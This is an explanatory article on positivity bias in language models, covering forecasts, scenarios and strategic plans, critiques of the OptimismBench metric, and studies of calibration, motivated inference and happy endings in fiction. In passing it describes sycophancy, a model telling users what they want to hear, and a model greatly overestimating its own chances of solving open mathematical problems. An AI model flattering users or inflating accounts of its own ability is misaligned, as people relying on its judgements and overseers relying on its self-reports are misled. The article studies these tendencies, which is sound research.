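# Positivity bias in language-model scenarios and strategic plans

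## What is positivity bias in scenarios and plans?

Positivity bias in a language model is a systematic tendency to produce content or judgements that are more favourable than the evidence or the request warrants. It matters when people use AI assistants such as ChatGPT to think about the future, for instance by imagining how an industry might look in ten years, or by drafting a strategy and listing what could go wrong with it.

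Suppose the director of a regional hospital asks an assistant for a five-year outlook and a plan. Here is one invented answer:

> The next five years offer exciting opportunities for the hospital. By embracing digital innovation, investing in its people and deepening its community partnerships, it can deliver outstanding care and secure sustainable growth.

And here is another:

> Emergency visits will probably keep rising, and the hospital will probably still be short of nurses in 2031. Surgery could grow, because the hospital in the next county closes its joint-replacement unit in 2028. To take those patients, the hospital should hire two anaesthetists by June 2027, at about $900,000 a year. If only one has signed by September, it should drop the expansion and lease out the spare operating theatre.

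The upbeat answer differs from the mixed one in three ways. Its valence (how favourable a text or outcome is) is higher. It is generic, because it would read the same for a different hospital. It also lacks implementation detail, since it assigns no tasks and sets no deadlines.

Critics tend to report these properties together. In *Response to the LLM discussion on Investigating Possible Futures*, Pink (2025), a futures anthropologist, commented on a long exchange in which Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek and other models discussed how AI could help researchers understand life in 2050. She found the exchange "inherently optimistic" and its appeal to empathy and evidence formulaic, and said it lacked an account of how anyone would analyse the data. She did not see the optimism purely as a fault, since some social scientists now put hope at the centre of their own work on the future. MIT Sloan Management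 Review's *Three Lessons From Chatting About Strategy With ChatGPT* makes a narrower criticism, that the answers are "somewhat generic" and close to the textbook, because a strategy must reflect one company's position and the tool has no access to inside knowledge.

The properties come apart easily. Each line below is invented advice for the same hospital.

| Advice | Favourable? | Particular to this hospital? | Steps, resources or dates? |
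| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgery will double by 2030: the next county's unit closes in 2028, and the two anaesthetists who start in June can take all its patients. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The hospital should take over joint replacements from the next county, though it will probably lose money on them at first. | Mixed | Yes | No |
| Appoint a transformation lead by 1 March, survey all staff by 30 April and set aside 2% of the budget for the changes they request. | Neutral | No | Yes |
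| Rising costs, staff shortages and cyberattacks threaten the hospital's survival, and its leaders must act decisively. | No | No | No |

So each property needs its own test. A reader can judge valence from a single answer. To judge genericness properly, the reader has to ask the same question about another hospital, or about a shipping company, and see how much of the answer changes. To judge implementation detail, the reader looks for steps, resources and dates. The remedies differ too. Telling the model to be more critical could turn the upbeat answer into the one in the last line of the table, which would be no more useful to the director.

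They are related in one way, because a vague answer is hard to prove too optimistic. "Can secure sustainable growth" is compatible with almost anything that happens by 2031, whereas the prediction about nurses could turn out to be wrong.

### What each kind of document is for

Whether a favourable answer is a fault depends on what the director wanted. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines forecasting as assigning probabilities to future events. If the director wanted a forecast, those probabilities should match how often the events happen, which researchers call calibration. For example, about 70% of the events that a forecaster puts at 70% should happen. A forecaster who puts good outcomes at 70% when they happen half the time is too optimistic.

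A scenario describes one possible future to help people prepare for it, not necessarily to predict it. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in dividing scenarios into predictive ones, which address what will happen, explorative ones, which address what can happen, and normative ones, which address how to reach a specific target. A normative scenario therefore ends well by design. Explorative scenarios usually come in sets, and a set may properly include a good future. For example, Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter (a slump in the field) to an intelligence explosion. The organisation chose them for diversity as well as plausibility, so that policymakers could test a policy against all five.

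Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, hold that a good scenario is "plausible, not probable". It should challenge what they call the ghost scenario, the future that managers already assume and on which the current strategy is based. At Unum Limited, a British provider of employee benefits, the ghost scenario mostly extended current trends, with moderate disruption from AI. The strategy team wrote three alternatives that varied how far AI would displace jobs and how far government would intervene in the labour market. Fazer, a Finnish food company, had seen climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions. Its team wrote a scenario in which countermeasures fail and the crops the company depends on suffer. A set of scenarios that all end well is weak, even if each one is plausible, because it doesn't challenge the ghost scenario.

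A strategic plan is a choice among competing options, together with the steps, resources and dates for carrying it out. Ivey Business Journal's *Enhancing Scenario Planning With AI* says most such plans position an organisation and give it a roadmap, and it describes scenario planning as an essential part of the exercise. Any plan aims at a good outcome, so a hopeful goal is not evidence of bias, but overly favourable estimates can be, such as those of how soon the anaesthetists will start and what they will cost. A hopeful tone may be useful. In FARSIGHT's *Why We Feel the Future Differently*, the neuroscientist Kerstin Preuschoff argues that optimism makes people more likely to begin a task and put effort into it, while her colleague Ewa Lombard makes a case for "defensive pessimism", or expecting bad outcomes and planning against them. Both arguments are about what gets people to act,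 not about how to make a probability more accurate.

A risk assessment lists what could go wrong, how likely each item is and how serious it would be. Nearly every line is unfavourable, so the tone is little help in detecting positivity bias. The bias would appear as missing risks and as estimates of likelihood and seriousness that are too low. For example, a hospital's risk assessment could list twenty mild risks and omit the one that would force the hospital to close.

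### Too positive compared with what?

The most direct baseline is what later happened. Paleka, Goel and colleagues treat this as the gold standard for evaluating forecasts. Evaluators ask questions that nobody can answer yet, wait, and score the predictions. This takes many questions, because an event with a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten. The results can also show that an optimistic forecast was correct. If eight in ten hospitals that open such a unit fill it, then 80% is the right forecast, even if it sounds too optimistic.

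Checking forecasts against outcomes can take months or years, so researchers often backtest, which means restricting a model to information from before some past date and asking it about events since. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways in which the answers leak. In 2021, it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 only in 2026 and a "yes" could not yet be on record. In another of their examples, a company shuts down early in a year and journalists write less about it afterwards, so researchers who generate questions from the news will rarely ask about its revenue that autumn, which was zero. Leaving out some failures in this way makes an optimistic forecaster look more accurate than it is. Plans are hard to judge by their outcomes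 in any case, because the director may ignore the plan, or may succeed partly because of it.

Comparing models with human experts is quicker, and it works for whole documents as well as probabilities. Researchers can ask a consultant and a model to write a plan for the same hospital, then compare the tone, steps and dates. This shows how the plans differ, but not which is right. Comparing forecasts can also be circular. Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out that people's forecasts from prediction sites may be in a model's training data or search results, so a model that matches them may have copied them.

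Experts, like other people, have an optimism problem of their own, though psychologists dispute its size. Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with those of their classmates. On average, they rated their own chances above average for good events and below average for bad ones, which cannot be true of everybody. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, object that the usual method can produce this pattern even when nobody is biased. If 6% of people will get a disease and everybody knows their own future, then on a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely), the 6% would answer +3 and the rest might answer −1. The average would be 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76, which a researcher would read as optimism. In five studies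 that controlled for such artefacts, they found no remaining optimism. Shepperd, Klein and colleagues (2013), in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism*, had already replied that this kind of criticism applies mainly to group comparisons with the average person, and is less damaging than it looks even there. It has much less force where researchers can compare people's estimates with an objective standard.

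The planning fallacy can be measured against the calendar. Kahneman and Tversky coined the term in 1979 for people's confidence that their own project will go as planned, even when they know that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 students when they would hand in their theses. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but the actual time averaged 55.5, excluding four students who had still not finished when the records stopped. Even when asked to assume that everything went as badly as possible, the students estimated an average of only 48.6 days. Buehler, Griffin and Ross's explanation is that people build a story of how the work will go and leave out how earlier work went. In a later experiment, the bias disappeared when students had to connect their past experience with the prediction.

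In that research, the worst-case estimates were less biased than the best estimates but no more accurate, missing by 23.2 days on average compared with 22.6. Making a forecaster more pessimistic can therefore correct the average bias without making individual forecasts more accurate. Observers who predicted how long somebody else would take overestimated the time. A model's forecast might therefore look pessimistic compared with the planner's but optimistic compared with an observer's, so a study that uses "human judgement" as its baseline has to specify whose judgement it means.

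A third baseline, the model's own consistency, can be checked without waiting for outcomes or consulting experts. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) give the example of a forecaster that puts both the Democrats and the Republicans at 60% to win the same election. A trader could sell that forecaster a bet on each party that pays one dollar, charge 60 cents for each, collect $1.20 and pay out at most a dollar. Paleka and colleagues compared results on ten kinds of consistency check with forecasters' Brier scores (the squared gap between a stated probability and the result, so lower is better). Some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, tracked accuracy closely, with correlations above 0.9. Others had little relation to it. The team also built a forecaster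 that corrected its own inconsistencies, but its accuracy did not improve.

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) measures optimism by asking a model separately for the percentage chances of success and failure, adding the two, and subtracting 100. The paper calls the result Skew and treats a positive value as optimism. But a model that gives the hospital's new unit a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of failure has a Skew of zero, even if most such units fail. Skew also doesn't identify which estimate is wrong. If a model puts success at 60% and failure at 55%, its Skew is +15, but it might be overestimating success, failure, or whichever outcome the question mentions. The paper's opening example, a startup with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, sounds hopeful but has a Skew of −15, which the formula counts as pessimism.

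Scenarios have no correct outcome, so the fairest comparison is often with what the user asked for. Policy Horizons Canada's *Three ways ChatGPT could support strategic foresight* (2023) describes how a user can request a story about the future and then refine it with a prompt such as "make it more dystopian". Unum's team asked for arguments that both supported and contradicted an assumption, so a one-sided answer would have failed to meet the request. By this baseline, a scenario is positively biased if it is more optimistic than the user requested. The baseline doesn't measure accuracy, so if a director asks for an encouraging forecast and gets one, the forecast doesn't count as biased even if it is badly wrong. Many requests, such as "a five-year outlook and plan", also leave the tone open, and the researcher then has to decide what a neutral answer would look like.

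### From base model to assistant

Developers make an assistant in two broad stages. They first train a base model on a very large body of text, which teaches it only to continue text. Given the director's request, a base model might answer it or might carry on with a second request in the same style. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Researchers can study what post-training changes by comparing a base model with its chat version, as Cho and Koshiyama do.

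Post-training commonly includes preference training, in which people read two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, developers often use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores new answers by estimating how much people would like them. In some versions, a model also makes the comparisons in place of people. The developers then adjust the assistant so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. The hospital plan's score would depend on its text and on what raters tend to like, not on what happens at the hospital in 2031.

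Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. It overlaps with positivity bias, since people often want good news, but the two can lead to opposite answers. If the director hints that she has decided to close the surgical unit, a sycophantic assistant would supply pessimistic figures, while one with a positivity bias would still predict growth.

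## Do models overrate the chance of good outcomes?

Models sometimes overrate the chance of good outcomes, but the evidence is weaker than the best-known result suggests. In July 2026, Cho and Koshiyama reported that 14 of the 16 models they tested with OptimismBench were optimistic. However, their score, Skew, measures whether the probabilities a model gives for success and failure add up to more than 100%. This fault, called overclaiming, is fairly common, but a model can overclaim without being optimistic. Studies that compare forecasts with real outcomes are better evidence, and they have found both optimism and pessimism.

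### How OptimismBench works

Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios, ten each on everyday life, study, work projects, business, public policy and health habits. In one, the owner of a neighbourhood clothing shop is deciding whether to sell online. The owner has basic computer skills but has never run an online shop, and a few regular customers have asked about ordering online. Each request to a model contained one scenario and one question, either about the good outcome (online sales become profitable) or about the bad one. The model had to answer with a whole number from 0 to 100 and a sentence or two of reasoning.

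Nobody knows the true chance that this shop will make a profit online, so Cho and Koshiyama could not check whether an answer was right. They checked whether the two answers agreed:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

The part in brackets is the chance of success that the failure answer implies. If a model gives a 45% chance of failure, the implied chance of success is 55%, so a direct answer of 65% for success gives a Skew of +10. Cho and Koshiyama repeated each question five to ten times and averaged the results. They treated answers of exactly 50 as refusals and left them out, but including them would have changed no model's score by more than 1.3 points.

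The benchmark has four versions of the task, or tracks, and the main track is the one just described. The calibration track has 15 items that state the relevant probability, for example, that a graduate school admits 25% of applicants. Every model repeated the stated rate, and the average offset was 0.00. Models can therefore turn a 25% chance of admission into a 75% chance of rejection, and the inconsistency appears only when they have to estimate the probability themselves. In the recommendation track, a model gives separate ratings for how strongly it would recommend an action and the alternative. In the salience track, it rates the significance of the opportunities and of the risks. Cho and Koshiyama ran the recommendation and salience tracks only as a pilot, with seven models and ten scenarios.

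On the main track, fourteen models had a positive Skew, from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored +10.0 and Meta's Llama 3.3-70B scored +13.1. The exceptions were two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. Smaller models also scored higher than larger ones at OpenAI and Google, but not at Mistral.

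These differences are not noise. The margin of error for each model is about two or three points, and the sign stayed the same when Cho and Koshiyama changed the instructions or the sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into the answers). Language also mattered little. Across six languages, scores varied nearly five times as much between models as between languages for the same model. So Skew is a stable property of a model, but it is hard to interpret.

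### What Skew detects

Without the brackets, Skew is P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so it depends only on the sum of the two probabilities. A model that gives the shop a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure scores 0, and so does one that gives it 10% and 90%, although the owner would draw opposite conclusions from them. The paper prints a real response that, like the startup example in the previous section, sounds hopeful but counts as pessimism. GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of failing it. Cho and Koshiyama compute a Skew of −8 and describe the answer as pessimistic.

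It helps to imagine that the true probability is known. Suppose the shop has a 40% chance of success, and a model puts success at 50% and failure at 70%. It has overestimated success by 10 points, which is an optimistic error, and failure by 10 points, which is a pessimistic one. Its Skew is +20, the sum of the two. This holds in general. If the true chance of success is p, then

Skew = [P(success) − p] + [P(failure) − (100 − p)]

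and p cancels out. That is why the benchmark needs no correct answers, but it is also why the score can't show optimism by itself. An optimist in the ordinary sense overestimates success and underestimates failure, and those errors push Skew in opposite directions. To measure optimism, one would subtract the second error from the first instead of adding them.

Without p, the subtraction can't show whether any one model is too hopeful, but it can show which of two models is more hopeful about the same scenarios, because p is the same for both. One easy way to compare models is to average each model's direct estimate of success with the estimate implied by its answer about failure. Cho and Koshiyama published the separate averages for six models, from a pilot with five runs per question, and the last column below adds the combined average.

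| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | Chance of success, averaging both answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

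The models are 21 points apart on Skew but only 5 in the last column, and their order changes. Sonnet, one of the benchmark's two pessimists, is slightly more optimistic in that column than Haiku and Gemini Pro, which both count as optimists. GPT-5.4 has a Skew of nearly +10 but gives failure a higher average probability than success.

Five of these six models still overclaim, and their answers depend a good deal on whether the user asks about success or failure. If the shop's owner asks only about the chance of success, GPT-5.4-mini will on average give a figure 14 points higher than Sonnet's. People drafting a plan may well ask only that, so the gap is real for them. But if the owner asks about the chance of failure, GPT-5.4-mini's figure will also be higher than Sonnet's, by 7 points.

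Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge part of this problem. They describe GPT-5.4-mini's pattern as "joint inflation, not directional optimism", but still count it among the fourteen optimistic models. They also say that Skew measures consistency rather than distance from human judgement, that its size is meaningful mainly for comparing models, and that they have no human baseline yet. Their claim that Sonnet underestimates opportunities but gives "near-accurate" estimates of failure is harder to defend, because it treats estimates close to 50% as accurate and nothing in the design makes 50% the right answer. If most such shops fail, Sonnet's 43% could be too high.

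Overclaiming matters in its own right, because a high Skew is a reason to distrust a model's probabilities. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models often break the rules of probability in ways that resemble human errors. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether the probability each of seven frontier models gave an event agreed with the probabilities it gave that event under different conditions. Consistency varied about 4.5-fold between the models, and persistent inconsistency on a question was a sign that the answer was wrong.

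A model that overrates both outcomes may be giving too much weight to whatever the question mentions. Psychologists have found that people similarly tend to judge a possibility more likely when it is described explicitly. A simple habit of saying yes is probably not the explanation. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) put nearly 38,000 variations of questions about legal texts to five models. In English, changing a neutral choice (is this clause valid or void?) into a yes/no question made the models say "no" more often. For four of the five, this held even when "no" meant agreeing, as in "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" However, these were one-word classifications, and a model that leans towards "no" there might still give percentages that are too high.

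### The other tests, by the same arithmetic

Cho and Koshiyama also told GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. They compare that 3.5-point fall with the model's Skew of +10.0 and conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the bias. But Skew adds two estimates, so if both fell by 3.5 points, Skew would fall by 7. A model that followed the warning perfectly might even keep the same Skew, because it would lower its estimate of success and raise its estimate of failure. If those estimates went from 60% and 50% to 50% and 60%, for example, the total would still be 110. A stable Skew is therefore no evidence that optimism survived the warning.

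To test for sycophancy, Cho and Koshiyama rewrote the scenarios so that the person in them was a stranger, "you" or a close friend asking for advice. Estimates moved by less than two points in both models, and the researchers conclude that sycophancy does not cause the tilt. The result does show that it makes little difference whom the scenario is about. However, a sycophantic model would respond to the answer the user hopes for, and none of the three versions indicates what that is.

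In another test, adding one encouraging sentence, for example that a startup had kept several customers through multiple contract cycles, raised the estimates by 13 to 15 points, and adding a discouraging one lowered them by 7 to 10. These shifts are larger than most differences between models. Such sentences are often good evidence, and a careful human forecaster would react to them too, so the shifts aren't necessarily a bias. But a director who describes only the encouraging facts will get a higher estimate.

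In the salience track, all seven models had a positive Skew, between +16 and +42, and the paper's interpretation is that models rate opportunities as more significant than risks. The Skew formula doesn't work here, because the two ratings need not add up to 100. If a model rates the hospital's opportunity in joint replacements at 80 and the risk at 90, its Skew is +70, even though it rated the risk higher. It is also unclear what the models had to do. The results refer to ratings from 0 to 100, but the prompt in the paper's appendix is to name the three most important factors and say whether each favours a good or a bad outcome.

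The recommendation track has the reverse problem. Six of the seven models had a negative Skew, down to −69.6 for Llama 3.3-70B, and the paper calls this caution. A score of −69.6 means that the model's support for acting and its support for the alternative totaled about 30 out of a possible 200, so it recommended neither. That may be reasonable. In one scenario, a city council can approve a bike-lane plan as it stands or postpone it for further study, and a sensible adviser might prefer to amend the plan. A cautious adviser, by contrast, who rates approval at 20 and postponement at 80, would have a Skew of zero.

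Cho and Koshiyama take the opposite signs of the two tracks as evidence that a model's bias depends on the task. Models may instead give high marks when rating how significant something is and low marks when rating how strongly to recommend it. The separate ratings would distinguish between these explanations by showing whether opportunities scored above risks.

Cho and Koshiyama's comparison of base models with their chat versions has attracted attention because it seems to show that post-training makes models optimistic or pessimistic. They gave the same 60 scenarios to eleven pairs of models, and the two models in each pair differed only in post-training. The skew score measures the total that a model gave to success and failure together, minus 100. With post-training, skew fell in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and rose in all four from Meta's Llama family.

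| Model | Base version: P(success) + P(failure) | Chat version: P(success) + P(failure) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 114.6 | 109.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 87.6 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100.4 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 116.1 | 102.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 116.1 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.3 | 107.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93.6 | 118.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 101.9 | 121.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.9 | 112.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 82.5 | 136.0 |
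| Mistral-Small-24B | 108.0 | 105.2 |

The largest shift in the Llama family looks like an improvement because it brought the combined probability of success and failure much closer to 100%. The total was 66% for the base version of Llama-3.2-1B and 107% for the chat version. Overall, post-training brought the total closer to 100% in five pairs of base and chat models and moved it further away in six. The comparison reports only Skew, so it doesn't show whether the chat versions assigned a higher probability to success, to failure, or to both.

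Post-training clearly changes how models assign probabilities, and the direction is consistent within each family. But the sample is small. Four out of four would happen by chance one time in sixteen, and models from the same family are not independent tests because they share much of their training. Base models also struggle with this kind of task. The two larger Llama base models gave a usable answer only about 60% of the time, and Mistral's did so 11% of the time. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that the families' different training methods explain the split.

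### Experiments that change what somebody wants

A cleaner test for optimism keeps the event the same and changes only whether anybody wants it to happen. *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models* (Yongsatianchot and Marsella, 2025) reports such a test of four models, run in spring 2025. It used four settings: drawing a ball from an urn, a hurricane, an American football game, and a match of quidditch, the sport in the Harry Potter books. Each prompt stated a probability, for instance that in 100 simulated trials the average chance of drawing a blue ball was 50%. The model then had to estimate the chance of that outcome. In some prompts nobody had a stake in the outcome, while in others the model played somebody for whom it was anything from highly undesirable to highly desirable.

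A wishful thinker would give outcomes they wanted a probability above 50% and outcomes they feared one below 50%. Only two models clearly did this, and only for sport, while playing a named character. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave a football result 66.5% when its character badly wanted it and 40% when its character dreaded it. DeepSeek V3 gave 62.5% and 33% for quidditch. No model showed wishful thinking with the urn, although people do even in abstract games of chance.

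In a second experiment, Yongsatianchot and Marsella tested six more models on the urn task with stronger prompts. They told the models to consider human biases and to let the character's emotions guide them, and finally told them that the character felt "really hopeful". Three models then showed the full pattern. Claude Opus 3, for example, estimated the chance of drawing the desired ball at 65.7% and the undesired one at 35.5%. In the same hopeful condition, Opus 3 and two other models gave estimates above 50% even when nothing was at stake, and some of their answers mentioned feeling optimistic.

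This is better evidence about optimism than Skew, because only desirability changes. It suggests that models don't inflate a probability merely because somebody would like the outcome. The evidence is limited, though, because the experiments tested whether a model can imitate a wishful person, not whether it is too hopeful when it answers as an assistant. Every prompt also stated the correct probability. OptimismBench's calibration track likewise found no inconsistency when the probability was given, but a hospital director who asks about a new surgical unit usually doesn't have that number. An experiment that varied desirability without stating the probability would be more informative.

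### Forecasts compared with what happened

Stock returns can be used to test whether models overrate good outcomes, because investors generally want prices to rise and the actual returns are on record. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o ten years of monthly returns for an unnamed company and asked it to forecast the next month's return. They did this for 500 randomly chosen combinations of company and month between 1926 and 2023. The forecasts averaged 2.0%, compared with 1.38% for the returns the model had been shown and 1.12% for the returns that followed. Compounded over a year, 2.0% a month is a gain of about 27%, while 1.12% a month is a gain of about 14%.

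Overclaiming can't explain this result, because a question about next month's return mentions neither a gain nor a loss. Part of the explanation is that GPT-4o hardly ever predicted a fall. In an earlier version of the study, with 9,954 company-months, fewer than one forecast in 200 was below zero. The model may have learned from finance texts that expected returns should be positive. But its middle and higher forecasts were also too high, which the lack of predicted falls doesn't explain.

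GPT-4o's forecasts of returns were too high on average, but they underestimated how often very large gains would occur. Chen, Green and colleagues also asked the model for a range that should contain the actual return 80% of the time. The range contained it 69% of the time, while 19% of returns were above the range and 11% were below it. The forecasts were more optimistic when the model was given a chart of returns than when it was given a chart of prices.

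GPT-4o also put too much weight on recent performance, which may matter more for planning than its optimism. It gave better forecasts to stocks that had just risen, although such stocks tended to fall back in these data. Telling the model to avoid human biases did little to reduce this tendency. The most effective prompt, which had the model first reflect on a well-known study of the problem, reduced it by roughly 30%. Chen, Green and colleagues found the same tendency in models from Anthropic and Google, but their evidence of excessive optimism comes from GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

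An optimistic forecast can also come from missing information. Wang (2026), in slides on ChatGPT's optimism about Chinese companies, proposes a test for this. If the model is optimistic because its training data included little of the negative news published in China, adding that news to the prompt should remove the optimism. If the training data included the news but the model gives it too little weight, rewording the prompt should change the forecast. Missing news would be the easier problem for a hospital director to fix, by adding it to the prompt.

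Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All three overestimated the probability of "yes", by an average of 12, 7 and 14 percentage points respectively. Their errors were also very similar, so consulting a second model would have given a user little protection. Overestimating "yes" differs from overestimating good outcomes, because it makes a model too hopeful when asked whether a vaccine will work but too pessimistic when asked whether a war will start.

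Part of this lean could be plain uncertainty. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, studied another forecasting site, Manifold, where only 42% of a large sample of ordinary questions resolved as "yes". A forecaster who knew nothing and always answered 50% would have overestimated "yes" by 8 points. To separate human optimism, their main subject, from a lean towards "yes", they used markets in which Manifold's users ask about their own lives, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday, and other users bet on the answer. In 6,150 such markets, "yes" happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points in markets about outside events. Markets on things the person would not want, such as falling ill, were not overpriced in this way, so the crowd was too hopeful about people's goals in particular.

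Similar evidence on models from 2026 is scarce. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket, including the two that OptimismBench classifies as pessimistic, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. On questions resolved after mid-2025, the four Claude models did slightly better than a forecaster who gave every question the same average probability. Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.1. But Li and colleagues report squared errors, which don't distinguish forecasts that were too high from those that were too low, so the results can't show whether Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 are pessimistic.

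The largest optimistic error is in a model's estimates of its own abilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of resolving 87 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and then tried to resolve them. Its estimates averaged 62%, which implies about 54 successes, but it solved only nine. The estimates were still somewhat useful, because the model solved three of the eight problems it had put between 80% and 89%, but only two of the 42 it had put between 50% and 59%. A planner could use them to decide what to try first, but not to predict how much would get done.

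Models can also be too pessimistic. *AI swarms overestimate ICU mortality risk* (Yesil, 2026) describes research in which models overestimated the risk that intensive-care patients would die, and became more pessimistic rather than more accurate when they revised their own decisions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, so these errors don't mean that AI is bad at forecasting generally.

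Comparisons with public opinion are weaker evidence, because the public could be wrong. *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-4 are far more optimistic than people about the creation of human-level AI.

Models may tend to overrate whatever event they are asked to estimate. That would explain why they overrated success in the mathematics study and death in the intensive-care study, whereas optimism would explain only the first. Two studies on different subjects can't establish this, but it would be easy to test. For several hundred real projects whose dates are on record, researchers could ask models how likely it is that, for example, a hospital unit will open by June and, separately, how likely it is that the opening will slip past June. A model that overrates whatever it is asked about would give both probabilities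 too high, while an optimistic model would give the first too high and the second too low.

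## Do the futures that models write end too well?

Models often give fiction overly happy endings. GPT-4 wrote far fewer unhappy endings than human screenwriters, and newer models still write stories whose endings are easy to guess. Whether model-written scenarios are also too positive is unknown, because nobody appears to have published a controlled study. Such a study would give people and models the same brief, then ask readers to rate how favourable each future is without telling them who wrote it. Foresight researchers have mostly asked whether model-written scenarios are useful and mention tone only in passing.

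### What foresight researchers noticed

Spaniol and Rowland (2023) made an early assessment of ChatGPT's output in *AI-assisted scenario generation for strategic planning*, considering how useful it was and whether it met conventional definitions of a scenario. They concluded that ChatGPT could produce any number of scenarios at almost no cost, but that their value depended on the user's skill in getting good raw material from it. They expected it to help scenario writers rather than replace them. The article is a reflection on practice and draws no conclusions about how positive or negative the scenarios were.

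IARAN's *Humans and machines, imagining futures together* describes a trial in which a foresight practitioner at the British Red Cross asked ChatGPT, Bing AI and Perplexity for scenarios of the UK's cost-of-living crisis. Bing offered a balanced set of three futures, in which the crisis improves, stabilises or worsens, but the practitioner found the results "deeply uninteresting". The practitioner then listed ways the main causes might develop, and ChatGPT turned the list into four futures, including "The Dire Straits" and "The 'Green' Dystopia". The latter is mild for a dystopia. Unemployment rises and many households still struggle, but energy supplies become more secure and cheap solutions ease the crisis somewhat.

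In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues worked with ten managers of a municipal energy and environmental company in Borås, Sweden. The managers formed two groups, and each group chose how seven trends in recycling would develop, for example whether energy would be cheap or its price volatile. The facilitators gave these choices to ChatGPT 3.5 and asked for a scenario. The managers then discussed the results, and six answered a survey, which had no question about tone. The paper's only remark about positivity is that, in one scenario, ChatGPT treated at least one trend as positive that some managers considered negative.

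However, the published prompts and scenarios suggest that ChatGPT made the good future better than the managers' list implied and the bad one worse. One group's prompt said that the public sector would manage most waste, and ChatGPT added that this made the system more efficient and sustainable. The other group's prompt gave the job to private companies, and ChatGPT added that this led to poor coordination. The second prompt also said that products would be recycled to the greatest extent possible, yet recycling became less efficient in the scenario. Two scenarios are a tiny sample, and the facilitators refined the drafts with further prompts, so they may have caused some of these changes.

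Larger experiments have had similar results. *Prompt Sentiment* (2025) reports that models amplify a prompt's emotional tone, most of all in creative writing and journalism, but soften it in finance and law. If they also amplify it in scenarios, a planner who asks for one good future and one bad one may get a good one with no setbacks and a bad one where nothing goes right, and neither would be much use for testing a plan.

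A set of scenarios can also be too favourable as a whole. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) say in *Polyscene* that scenarios should be consistent, relevant to the decision and different in structure, as well as plausible and challenging. Their program uses no language model. An analyst specifies which events are possible, and the program works out every outcome that a fixed number of events can produce. It doesn't rank the outcomes, so familiar futures have no advantage. Starting from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021, with up to five events allowed, it produced eight scenarios, which included each of the three wars that broke out among those countries in the next five years.

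A set like this could provide the baseline that studies of language models lack. Researchers could ask a model for eight scenarios from the same starting point and count how many contain a war. The baseline would be explicit but not neutral, because the analyst who lists the possible events also determines how many of them are bad.

### Happier and more predictable fiction

The best evidence that models write overly happy endings comes from film synopses. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 819 Wikipedia synopses of recent films that were not well known. They gave GPT-4 each film's genre, along with a reworded title and opening situation, and had it write its own synopsis. Annotators with training or experience in analysing stories then classified 440 of the synopses by how the main character's fortunes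 change.

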